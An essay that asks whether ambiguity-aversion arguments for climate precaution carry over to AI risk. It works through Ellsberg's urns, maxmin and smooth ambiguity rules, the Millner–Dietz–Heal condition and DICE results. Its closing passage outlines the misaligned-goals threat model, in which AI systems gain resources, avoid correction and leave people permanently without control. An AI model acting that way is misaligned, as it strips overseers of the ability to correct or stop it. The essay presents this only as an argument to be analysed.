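# Climate Change and AI Risk: Do Ambiguity-Based Arguments for Precaution Carry Over?

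## Ambiguity aversion and the argument from climate to AI

A central question in climate policy is how much a society should pay now to avoid a later harm of unknown size. Most of the money goes to abatement, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Economists usually choose the amount by assigning a probability to each possible outcome and picking the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This method needs a single set of probabilities, but climate scientists have produced several that conflict. Some economists have therefore argued that a society that dislikes unknown odds should cut emissions more than this method implies.

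In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix a single probability for each outcome. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over options with unknown odds, other things equal. Precaution means taking a costly measure now that lowers the probability or severity of a later harm.

Some writers make a parallel argument about advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody can give a well-founded probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so they conclude that governments should impose safeguards without waiting for better evidence. Climate change is the natural precedent, since economists have worked out the theory for it in some detail.

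### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes made a similar contrast between roulette and the prospect of a European war. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, draws finer distinctions.

Under risk, people can list the outcomes and give each a probability. This is nearly possible within a single climate model. The economists Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, explain that such models are chaotic, so small differences in starting conditions lead to quite different paths over several decades. Modellers run the same model many times and count how often each result appears. The resulting probabilities are sound if and only if the model is right. An AI counterpart would be the error rate of a fixed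 program on a task it repeats thousands of times under constant conditions.

Under bounded uncertainty, people know the range in which the truth lies but nothing about where in that range it is. Sunstein imagines a regulator who knows only that the chance of a catastrophic outcome from climate change is between 2% and 30%. In his AI example, the range applies to the benefits. Certain uses of AI cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, with no probabilities assigned within that range. Even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator can tell without any probabilities that a ban would be a mistake.

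Under pure Knightian uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities or even a useful band of probabilities. Sunstein's AI example is whether the chance that the technology will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. There are no observed frequencies from which to estimate that chance, and he doubts that people who treat probability as a degree of belief have any basis for one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has put climate change in the same category because the climate system's complexity prevents reliable probabilities for the size, distribution and timing of the costs. The 2% to 30% band suggests that this classification is open to dispute. There is no sharp line between the categories, and Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare".

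Ignorance is worse still, because people cannot even list what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) place frontier AI in this category. Their examples include behaviour that emerges only after release, when users find applications that no developer foresaw. They contrast this with climate science, where researchers track defined quantities such as sea level, the distribution of temperatures and the rate of species extinction, and have physical and ecological models for most of them. Some ignorance about climate remains, for instance about a chain of effects between parts of the climate system that no current model represents, but it is a small part of the problem.

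Ambiguity covers the bounded and pure kinds of Knightian uncertainty. Ignorance is a harder case because economists' decision rules for ambiguity require a list of possible models.

### Ellsberg's urns

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of sensible-looking axioms acts as if they had assigned a single probability to each event, however little is known about it, and then maximised expected utility. The decision theorist Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a class of choices in which many reasonable people violate the axioms and do not wish to obey them.

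The simpler of his two cases has two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with red and black balls in unknown proportions. People bet on a colour and win $100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, which implies that they think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half. They also prefer the known urn when betting on black, which implies that they think the same about black. But the two chances must add up to one, so no single probability fits both preferences.

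His other case uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the remaining 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People tend to prefer the bet on red to the bet on black. Offered the lower two bets, they tend to prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black. The second implies the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some event, that shared payoff should not affect the choice between them. Here, raising the shared payoff for yellow from $0 to $100 reverses the preference.

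Ellsberg tried the choices on leading theorists of the day. Some obeyed the axioms, but others, including Savage, broke them and stood by their choices after reflection, which suggests that the violations were not just careless. Heal and Millner cite later experiments in which people kept to the same pattern after the experimenters had explained the violation to them. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the rest. His examples count against the claim that a rational person must have a single probability for everything, but they do not establish that a rational person must be averse to ambiguity.

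### Two rules for choosing under ambiguity

The two best-known replacements for Savage's theory both start from a model set, the collection of probability models that a decision maker regards as possible. For the 90-ball urn, the set contains every split of the 60 balls. For climate, it might contain the published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

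Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. It gives an option $f$ the value

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\int u(f(s))\,dp(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $f(s)$ is the outcome of the option in state $s$, $u$ is the utility of that outcome and $C$ is the model set. In plain terms, the decision maker works out the option's expected utility under every model, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest.

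The rule reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. The bet on red has expected utility 1/3 under every model. The bet on black has expected utility between 0 and 2/3, depending on the model, so the rule assigns it the minimum, 0. "Black or yellow" has expected utility 2/3 under every model, while "red or yellow" can be as low as 1/3. The rule therefore ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow".

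Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from their own axioms, as Savage derived expected utility from his. Their axiom of ambiguity aversion is a preference for hedging, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

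Maxmin expected utility differs from maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome and uses no probabilities. The two agree only if the model set is so wide that, for every option, some model makes the worst outcome certain. Sunstein discusses maximin, and his main reservation is that it can sacrifice too much when large gains are at stake. Much of the climate economics instead uses rules that keep the models' probabilities.

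The smooth ambiguity model is the other rule. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, have the decision maker put weights on the models and take an average in two stages:

$$V(f)=\sum_m \mu_m\,\phi\big(E_m[u(f)]\big)$$

Here $E_m[u(f)]$ is the option's expected utility under model $m$, $\mu_m$ is the decision maker's weight on that model, and $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If $\phi$ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, the decision maker dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot from model to model.

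Suppose, for example, that the unknown urn is either all red or all black, with equal weight on each. A bet on red has expected utility 1 under one model and 0 under the other. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the bet's value is 0.5, the same as a bet on the half-red urn. If $\phi$ is the square root, the bet on the unknown urn still scores 0.5, but the bet on the half-red urn scores about 0.71. The unknown urn is now worth only as much as an urn known to have 25 red balls in 100. The difference between 50 red balls and 25 is an ambiguity premium, the part of an option's value, or of a policy's stringency, due to ambiguity aversion alone.

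Heal and Millner describe the same effect as a shift of weights. With a concave $\phi$, an improvement counts for more under models where expected utility is low. The ambiguity-averse planner therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser who has moved some weight toward the pessimistic models. As the curvature of $\phi$ grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

The smooth model has an advantage for comparing two problems. The model set and the weights $\mu$ describe what the decision maker believes, and $\phi$ describes how much the decision maker minds not knowing. Klibanoff and colleagues present this separation as a key feature of their model. It lets one hold the attitude fixed, move from climate to AI, and see the effect of the change in the models alone. Under maxmin, the set $C$ represents both beliefs and attitude, so a wide set may reflect either poor evidence or a cautious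 temperament.

In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the smooth model a firmer foundation by deriving it from axioms about ordinary choices. They also study the special case in which the decision maker believes that observation could eventually reveal the true probabilities. Climate sensitivity roughly fits this case. It is harder to say what observations would reveal the true probability of an AI catastrophe before one happened.

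### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Bayesians object to both rules mainly because the rules give up the sure-thing principle, which is hard to dispute on its own. Together with Savage's other axioms, the principle requires a single probability for every event. Bayesians conclude that a person who pays extra for known odds is being inconsistent, and that governments should not build this inconsistency into policy. Milton Friedman went further and rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that people's choices do imply such probabilities, but so do the choices of his two Labradors, and this does not show that the probabilities have any basis.

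In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) give the fuller reply. They concede that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle and that the principle "appears eminently rational", but deny that rationality is only consistency. A person could satisfy all of Savage's axioms while being certain that smoking is harmless. Beliefs must also fit the evidence, and where there is no evidence, a precise probability is a pretence. Their example is a lecture titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who doesn't know what either word means, or even which discipline they come from, can assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites, but has no reason to act on it. Nor does a government have reason to attack a suspected nuclear state on the strength of a 90% estimate when experts disagree and an estimate of 20% would have meant peace.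 The paper argues that in such cases there may be no perfectly rational choice, only a compromise between consistency and justification.

This seems right, but it makes ambiguity aversion only permissible, not obligatory. The argument about precaution needs at least permissibility. Gilboa and colleagues also mention two ways of deciding when the evidence runs out: keeping to the status quo until there is good reason to leave it, or guarding against the worst case. Only the second produces an ambiguity premium. For AI, it is also unclear what the status quo would be. It could mean that development continues as it has or that the technology stays where it is now.

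Heal and Millner favour ambiguity-averse rules for climate, but they accept that a person may consider all this and still prefer expected utility, which requires inventing some of the probabilities. Climate policy is a sequence of decisions, and they also report that a planner who uses maxmin over several periods can abandon a sensible plan merely because time has passed, unless the model set satisfies a special restriction. The many-period version of the smooth model does not need that restriction. AI policy is also a sequence of decisions, so this is another reason to frame the comparison in terms of the smooth model.

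### The argument by analogy

The argument from climate to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts' models of climate change conflict, and the evidence does not show which model is right.
2. A decision maker can reasonably be averse to that conflict.
3. In economic models of climate policy, this aversion raises the best level of abatement.
4. The dangers of advanced AI are at least as ambiguous as the dangers of climate change.
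5. So ambiguity aversion should raise the best level of AI precaution as well.

Policy writers tend to reach the conclusion with a shorter argument. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn is imprudent, and he names climate change and AI together. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal argument that, given the worst-case scenario for AI, Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat.

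The claim that climate models conflict is well supported. Heal and Millner collect published distributions for climate sensitivity and find that they differ substantially. Nobody can weight these distributions objectively, because research groups calibrate their models on related data and share some assumptions. Election forecasters can weight opinion polls by their past accuracy, but climate-economy models have almost no track record, because there has been only a little warming in the 150 years or so since industrialisation. The economic half of these models is weaker than the physics, because no one has an empirically validated damage function, the assumed relation between warming and economic loss.

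The claim that AI is at least as ambiguous as climate change is also hard to dispute. Carpenter and colleagues would say the claim understates the problem. But a planner cannot tell from greater ambiguity alone which way to adjust policy.

The argument is weakest in the step from the climate result to the AI conclusion. Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal showed, for abatement, that ambiguity aversion raises precaution if precaution helps most under the most pessimistic models, and lowers it if precaution helps least under them. The AI conclusion therefore needs an unstated premise, that AI precautions also do the most good under the most pessimistic models, and the four stated premises don't support it. Someone could accept all four and still hold, without contradiction, that ambiguity aversion is a reason for less AI precaution. One could also question whether ambiguity aversion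 is reasonable, but that challenge would apply equally to the climate argument.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, lists climate change among the many analogies for AI. It argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, for example by widening the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, but that transferring a policy directly requires more similarity. The argument from ambiguity is closer to direct transfer, because it carries over the sign of an effect. Carbon dioxide and computing can still differ in any number of ways, as long as the condition holds for both.

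### Eight attributes of two long-term problems

The most systematic list of possible differences is in Ojanen's (2025) *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*. Ojanen objects that policy researchers group climate change and emerging technology together as "long-term problems" without looking at how they differ. The paper compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how governments can handle them: scientific certainty, temporality, linearity, path dependence, society's capacity to address the problem, the costs involved, spatiality and accountability.

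The overall finding, which AI safety advocates might not expect, is that climate change may be harder to govern over the long term than AI because it involves a plainer conflict between generations. Both could cause irreversible lock-in in extreme scenarios, climate change through tipping points and AI through misaligned advanced systems, and Ojanen concludes that such lock-in calls for precautionary governance. This supports precaution on both problems, but on the basis of irreversibility. A planner with no aversion to ambiguity could accept that argument, so it cannot replace the missing premise.

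Five alleged differences bear on that premise, and each falls under one or more of Ojanen's headings. The first is scientific certainty. Climate scientists share a physical account of how emissions cause warming, while AI researchers have no agreed mechanism by which AI would lead to catastrophe, so it is unclear where the model set should come from. The second concerns temporality and linearity, where the worry is that AI harm could arrive suddenly, with little chance to learn and correct course. The third is path dependence. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each tonne adds to later damage, and AI has no obvious counterpart to the tonne. The fourth is the capacity to address the problem, since people disagree about whether the proposed controls would lower the danger from AI at all. The fifth is the costs involved, which include the benefits society would forgo by holding AI back. Sunstein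 expects those benefits to be extraordinary in health and safety as well as money.

Spatiality and accountability matter less for the ranking of models, though they affect whether countries can agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI development moves faster than the climate problem, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. Its example of successful cooperation is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which had clear scientific consensus, identifiable substitutes and money for poorer countries. Competition can also affect whether the condition holds. A safeguard that rivals evade does little good under any model, and the models with the worst outcomes may be the ones in which rivals evade it most.

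## When ambiguity aversion raises precaution: the climate results

The climate argument depends on a condition that Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) derived for abatement in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*. They first modelled a planner who chooses once how much to abate, then used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate, to estimate how large the effect of ambiguity aversion might be.

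### The condition

Let $a$ be the level of abatement and $EU_m(a)$ the expected utility of that level under model $m$. With the weights $\mu_m$ and the concave function $\phi$ of the smooth ambiguity model, the planner picks the $a$ that maximises

$$V(a)=\sum_m \mu_m\,\phi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

Assume that abatement has diminishing returns under every model, so that each $EU_m(a)$ is concave. At the best level, a little more abatement neither raises nor lowers $V$:

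$$\sum_m \hat\mu_m(a)\,EU_m'(a)=0,\qquad \hat\mu_m(a)=\frac{\mu_m\,\phi'\big(EU_m(a)\big)}{\sum_n \mu_n\,\phi'\big(EU_n(a)\big)}$$

The term $EU_m'(a)$ is the net gain from a little more abatement under model $m$. The adjusted weights $\hat\mu_m$ replace the expected-utility planner's $\mu_m$ and shift weight toward pessimistic models.

Greater ambiguity aversion shifts more weight to pessimistic models, but this raises abatement only if abatement is worth more under those models than under the others. A planner can become more pessimistic about the climate and also less convinced that abatement is worth its cost.

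The paper's Proposition 2 compares two rankings of the models, one by expected utility and one by the gain from more abatement. If the rankings are exactly opposite, so that a worse model always has a larger gain, they are "anti-comonotonic", and greater ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If the rankings are the same, they are "comonotonic", and greater aversion lowers it.

The proof starts from the old optimum, where the weighted average of the gains is zero, so the gains are positive in some models and negative in others. Greater aversion moves weight toward the models with low expected utility. If those models also have the largest gains, the average turns positive and the planner abates more. If they have the smallest gains, the average turns negative and the planner abates less. The proposition assumes the ranking at every level of abatement, but the proof uses it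 only at the old optimum, so an analyst can check the condition there.

Intuitively, the condition is about whether precaution narrows or widens the spread of expected utility across models. Take a bad model and a good one, where the bad model gives lower expected utility. Each extra unit of abatement narrows the gap between them if it raises expected utility more under the bad model, and widens the gap if it raises expected utility more under the good one. An ambiguity-averse planner dislikes the gap because it measures how much depends on which model is right. Precaution that narrows the gap works like the coin toss that removes the ambiguity from an urn.

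The condition does not cover every case. With many models, the two rankings may be neither opposite nor identical, and the direction of the effect then depends on the particular numbers.

### Why climate policy probably meets it

Millner and colleagues illustrate the condition with two models. Under the insensitive model, emissions have no effect on the climate, so abatement is a pure cost. Under the sensitive model, the climate ends up in a state of high damage or a state of low damage, and abatement makes low damage more likely. Let $u_0$ be utility in today's climate, $\Lambda(a)$ the cost of abatement, $\pi(a)$ the probability of low damage, and $d_H$ and $d_L$ the losses in the two states. Then

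$$EU_{\text{insensitive}}=u_0-\Lambda(a)$$

$$EU_{\text{sensitive}}=u_0-\Lambda(a)-\big[d_H-\pi(a)(d_H-d_L)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the expected damage. Abatement costs the same under both models, so their expected utilities differ by exactly this damage, which abatement reduces. The sensitive model therefore has lower expected utility and a larger gain from abatement at every level of abatement. If abatement has diminishing returns and rising marginal costs, Proposition 2 applies, and ambiguity aversion raises abatement.

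The example assumes that the planner knows what abatement costs, and that abatement works under the model in which it is needed. Climate science gives good grounds for the second assumption. Climate sensitivity governs how much harm emissions do, and therefore how much harm cutting them prevents. Avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents more warming if the sensitivity is 5°C than if it is 2°C.

In the journal version of *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) judge that climate policy as a whole probably meets the condition. They accept that ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions works in the opposite direction, but expect it to matter much less than the possibility of a climate sensitivity above about 6°C. In *Robust Abatement Policy with Uncertainty About Environmental Disasters*, Niu and Zou (2024) find that the best level of abatement also rises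 with ambiguity aversion when the ambiguity is about how often disasters strike. In their model, the benefit of a little more abatement is proportional to the frequency of disasters, so an ambiguity-averse planner, who gives more weight to the models with frequent disasters, values abatement more.

The 2010 paper has another example, whose solution contains a sign error. Damages follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and each unit of abatement removes a fixed share of them at a constant cost. The paper reports that ambiguity aversion raises abatement when expected benefits exceed costs and lowers it when they do not, but maximising the paper's own objective gives the reverse. When expected benefits fall short of costs, the planner leaves some damage in place, and aversion raises abatement toward the level that removes all of it. When benefits exceed costs, the linear set-up leads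 the planner to abate past that level, and aversion brings abatement back down to it. The journal version omits the example. The corrected example agrees with the general argument, because every model gives the same expected utility when all damage is removed. It also shows that ambiguity aversion can raise the chosen level of a precaution that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### A worked example

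Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce utility by 100 units and a precaution would reduce it by 4. Under model S (safe), the chance of the catastrophe is zero. Under model D (danger), the chance is 20%, and the precaution lowers it to 10%. The planner gives S a weight of 0.9 and D a weight of 0.1.

| | Model S | Model D | Weighted average | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | −20 | −2 | −20 |
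| Precaution | −4 | −14 | −5 | −14 |

Expected utility is higher without the precaution (−2 versus −5), but maxmin expected utility is higher with it (−14 versus −20). The precaution loses 4 under S and gains 6 under D. It meets the condition because it helps most under the worse model, narrowing the gap between the models from 20 to 10.

The smooth model lies between these two rules. A convenient choice is $\phi(U)=-e^{-\theta U}$, where a larger $\theta$ means more ambiguity aversion. The next table gives the certain loss that a planner considers equivalent to each option.

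| Ambiguity aversion $\theta$ | No precaution | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.05 | −3.2 | −5.3 |
| 0.12 | −5.8 | −5.7 |
| 0.2 | −9.2 | −6.5 |
| Without limit (maxmin) | −20 | −14 |

Aversion makes both options look worse, especially the unprotected one, and the planner switches to precaution at a $\theta$ of about 0.12. This is strong aversion, since a planner at that point would accept a certain loss of 5.8 to escape a position that loses 2 on average. Meeting the condition therefore determines only the direction of aversion's effect, and a mildly averse planner still turns this precaution down.

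Maxmin does not use the weights, so a maxmin planner would adopt the precaution even if D had a weight of one in a million. The decision depends entirely on whether D is in the model set. An expected-utility planner would adopt the precaution only if D had a weight above 0.4.

Ambiguity aversion can also reduce precaution. Suppose the catastrophe lowers utility by 100 and the precaution lowers it by 4. Under a mild model, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the precaution removes it. Under a severe model, the chance is 20%, and the precaution has no effect because past emissions have already determined whether the catastrophe happens. A planner who maximizes expected utility with equal weights on the models adopts the precaution, which yields −14 rather than −15. A maxmin planner, who compares worst cases, rejects it because it lowers the worst case from −20 to −24. The precaution also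 widens the gap in expected utility between the models from 10 to 20.

### The DICE experiment

Climate sensitivity is a real case of conflicting models. Millner and colleagues took 20 published probability distributions for it, weighted them equally and ran DICE for sensitivities between 1°C and 10°C. They compared three emissions paths from Nordhaus's work: business as usual and two that aim to limit atmospheric carbon dioxide, one to 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level) and the other to 420.

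The experiment fixes each policy path in advance, rather than searching for the best one, and measures how much better off the world would be than under business as usual. It expresses the welfare from each path as the constant level of consumption per person that would give the same welfare. In the main runs the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, and the planner discounts future utility by only 0.1% a year. A similar coefficient, $\xi$, measures ambiguity aversion and runs from 0 to 50. The authors take 10, the upper end of a range that other economists derived from laboratory experiments, as representative of an ambiguity-averse person.

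Much depends on the damage function. In DICE, 2.5°C of warming reduces world output by 1.7%, and 5°C reduces it by 6.5%. The economist Martin Weitzman thought 6.5% remarkably low, since 5°C is more than the difference in temperature between today and the last ice age. His alternative gives the same loss as DICE at 2.5°C, but 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C.

| Path and damage function | Gain with no ambiguity aversion | Gain with ambiguity aversion |
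|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm, DICE damages | 0.63% | 0.76% ($\xi=50$) |
| 420 ppm, DICE damages | 0.09% | 0.25% ($\xi=50$) |
| 560 ppm, Weitzman damages | about 20% | about 45% ($\xi=10$) |

With DICE damages, even extreme ambiguity aversion adds only 0.13 percentage points to the gain from the 560 path. With Weitzman damages, in the form used in the 2012 version by Millner and colleagues, moderate ambiguity aversion more than doubles an already large gain.

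The 20 distributions differ most in the probability they give to very high climate sensitivities. Low sensitivities produce little warming even under business as usual, so disagreement about their probability hardly affects welfare. At high sensitivities there is a lot of warming, and the damage function determines how much this matters. If 5°C of warming reduces output by 6.5% in a world that has grown much richer, models that give different probabilities of 5°C still give similar expected utilities. If it reduces output by 25%, with steeply rising losses beyond that, the same differences in probability lead to widely different expected utilities.

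A formula for the social discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future consumption, makes the comparison more exact. Millner and colleagues take it from earlier work by Christian Traeger and by Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger:

$$\rho=\delta+\eta g-\frac{\eta^2}{2}(\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2)-\frac{\xi\,|1-\eta^2|\,\sigma_0^2}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount rate on utility, $\eta$ the coefficient of risk aversion, $g$ the average growth rate of consumption, $\sigma^2$ the variance of growth within a model, and $\sigma_0^2$ the variance of average growth between models. Only the last term comes from ambiguity aversion. It lowers the discount rate, which gives distant climate damage more weight, and its size depends on $\sigma_0^2$. With DICE damages, the variances are less than a millionth of the average growth rate at every date, so the term is negligible. With Weitzman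 damages, the spreads are 10 to 100 times larger relative to growth in the twenty-second century. The formula does not correspond exactly to the DICE runs, but it matches their pattern. For example, the ambiguity term vanishes when $\eta=1$, and the simulations also show no effect of ambiguity aversion at that value, whichever damage function is used. The size of the premium therefore also depends on the form of the utility function, which is chosen for mathematical convenience.

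The steep part of the damage function matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Economists usually estimate the loss at about 2.5°C of warming and extrapolate to higher temperatures with a formula that, in the 2010 paper's words, is "essentially unsupported by data of any sort". The experiment treats each damage function in turn as known. A fuller treatment would include both in the model set, which would probably strengthen the case for abatement, since steeper damages make the future worse and increase the gain from avoiding warming.

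Millner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume that their list of possible states is complete, which rules out surprises, and they do not model gradual learning. Modeling it would require tracking beliefs about 20 distributions with 59 variables, too many for standard methods. They instead calculated two extremes, one in which scientists resolve the ambiguity after 30 years and one in which they never do. With DICE damages, the two extremes give almost identical results.

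### Why a later study found a very small premium

Svenn Jensen and Christian Traeger reached a much less striking conclusion in *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (2022). They also used DICE and a smooth ambiguity model, but their planner chooses abatement and saving afresh every year. It starts with a best guess of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a variance of 3, and revises it as it observes temperatures.

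Jensen and Traeger measure the effect on the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by one more tonne, which is also the best carbon tax. In their preliminary draft, raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 a tonne to the cost for 2015. In their conference slides from the following month, the premium along the best path ranges from less than 1% to 8%, depending on the degree of aversion. They conclude that a planner who ignores ambiguity and uses the best available probabilities makes only a small error.

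The two studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest. Both find a small effect with standard DICE damages. The large effect that Millner and colleagues report comes from Weitzman's damage function. Jensen and Traeger rely mainly on the standard function, though they also try a steeper, cubic one with lower levels of aversion. Several other differences in method also matter, most importantly whether policy can respond to new information.

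In the earlier experiment, governments on the business-as-usual path keep to it for two centuries, even if climate sensitivity turns out to be 8°C. Jensen and Traeger's planner would see temperatures rising and cut emissions harder. This makes the worst models less bad, so the models' outcomes differ less and an ambiguity-averse planner has less to guard against. Their calculations support this explanation, because the premium on the social cost of carbon rises to almost 150% away from the best path, where carbon dioxide is very high and climate sensitivity remains very uncertain. Their companion paper, *Pricing Climate Risk*, finds the same for ordinary risk. The extra carbon price due to risk falls once the model lets future policymakers react to what they observe.

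Jensen and Traeger also represent uncertainty differently, using a single normal distribution for climate sensitivity. This makes learning easy to calculate but gives very little probability to extreme values, whereas most published estimates have fatter upper tails. Jensen and Traeger say that fat tails could increase the premium but that they do not model them. This is a serious limitation, because the upper tails produced most of the effect in the earlier experiment.

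A third explanation concerns other studies that let policy respond and still find large premiums. Many of these use robust control, which guards against the worst model within some allowed range. Jensen and Traeger point out that this is close to maxmin, and so to infinite ambiguity aversion. They attribute the large premiums to this extreme attitude and not to ambiguity itself.

They also object in principle to taxing carbon more today merely because later, better-informed governments might fail to raise the tax if the climate proves very sensitive. This objection has force if today's planner can count on later governments to respond. If those governments are likely to respond slowly, the larger premium away from the best path is the relevant one. The choice between the two figures therefore depends partly on a forecast of what later governments will do.

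The theorem also doesn't directly cover these dynamic models, because Proposition 2 concerns a single choice. When decisions follow one another, Jensen and Traeger find that ambiguity aversion enters the carbon price in two ways. A pessimism term shifts weight toward bad outcomes, as in the theorem, and raises the price. A prudence term reflects a desire to save for an uncertain future, and its effect can vary in size and sign. They note that Andreas Lange and Nicolas Treich had already found no general answer about the direction of the effect, even in a two-period model. The premium is positive in all of Jensen and Traeger's own calculations.

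### Where the ambiguity matters most

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) compares ambiguity about climate models with other sources of uncertainty. In its model, a planner chooses emissions, ordinary investment and spending on research into a technology that would end emissions. An imaginary opponent shifts the probabilities against the planner, subject to a penalty for large shifts. A smaller penalty represents more aversion. Applied to the weights on climate models, this method amounts to a version of the smooth ambiguity model.

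They applied this aversion to one part of the model at a time. The table shows the results for the higher of their two main levels of aversion.

| Aversion applies to | Social cost of global warming (model units) | Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | Research spending (share of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 9.32 | 0.63% |
| Climate models | 54.6 | 9.31 | 0.64% |
| Damages | 59.5 | 9.27 | 0.71% |
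| Economic productivity | 53.5 | 9.33 | 0.58% |
| New technology | 133.4 | 8.79 | 2.23% |
| All of these | 187.3 | 8.48 | 3.34% |

Barnett and colleagues use 144 climate models, and ambiguity about them has almost no effect. Few of the models are extreme, so giving those more weight raises the average estimate of warming per unit of emissions by only about 5%. Ambiguity about damages raises the social cost of warming by about 9%, and emissions fall by about half a percent. These figures fit Jensen and Traeger's finding better than the Weitzman case, though the model's damage functions are also less abrupt than a sudden collapse. Barnett and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations of mechanisms because their model is too stylised for a full calibration.

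Most of the response comes from ambiguity about whether and when research will succeed, and it consists mainly of more spending on research. Aversion makes success look more distant, which weakens the case for spending, but it also makes a world without the technology look worse, which raises the value of success. In the table the second effect is larger, but Barnett and colleagues find that at more extreme levels of aversion the incentive to invest weakens again. So in a single model, increasing ambiguity aversion can first strengthen and then weaken the case for a precaution, if the ambiguity is about whether the precaution will work.

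The climate precedent is therefore conditional, and the size of the effect depends on the damage at high temperatures, which nobody has observed, and on how well later governments respond. The S and D example assumes both the size and the direction of the effect. It makes the stakes large by setting a loss of 100 against a cost of 4. It also assumes that the precaution halves the danger under model D, and without some such assumption ambiguity aversion would not favour the precaution.

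## No agreed mechanism: where the probability models come from

Models S and D in the worked example were only illustrations, but a government that applied the theory would have to defend every model in its set, because under maxmin a single extra model can reverse the decision. Climate economists can justify at least part of their models with physics and measurement. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have no agreed account of how the harm would occur, so their models have to come from other sources.

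### How well tested the climate models are

The quality of the evidence varies widely within climate economics. Heal and Millner consider the basic physics well established, because the same principles have succeeded in countless applications unrelated to global warming. The evidence on feedbacks is weaker. Warming changes cloud cover, which affects how much radiation the planet absorbs and emits, and this changes the warming in turn. Clouds form on a finer scale than the grid of a global climate model, so each modelling group represents them in its own simplified way. The feedback probably adds to warming, but nobody knows by how much. This is one reason the 20 distributions for climate sensitivity in the DICE experiment conflict.

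The economics is much weaker. Heal and Millner call the treatment of damage, growth and technical change in climate-economy models "largely ad hoc", because modellers choose it mainly for convenience and precedent. In DICE, the modeller supplies the future paths of productivity, population and abatement costs. In PAGE and FUND, two other climate-economy models, the modeller enters the whole baseline path of world output by hand. Such a model may reproduce one century of growth and still predict the next poorly. Economists also disagree about how much weight the welfare of future generations deserves, which no observation could settle.

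Including the physical models in the model set is therefore justified in a way that including the damage functions is not. But the ambiguity premium in DICE comes mainly from damage at high temperatures, where economists are extrapolating, so a critic who rejects AI risk estimates as guesswork would have to reject much of that premium too.

Even a poorly founded climate-economy model returns an expected utility for each level of abatement, so an analyst can also calculate how much a little more abatement would help. A bare probability provides neither figure, and the Millner–Dietz–Heal condition needs both for every model.

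### What stands in for a model of AI catastrophe

The most discussed argument concerns misaligned goals, which are goals that differ from those an AI system's developers intended. In outline, developers build systems that are more capable than people at most tasks, and training leaves some of these systems with unintended goals. Gaining resources and avoiding correction help with almost any goal, so these systems try to do both. People fail to notice or stop them and permanently lose control.

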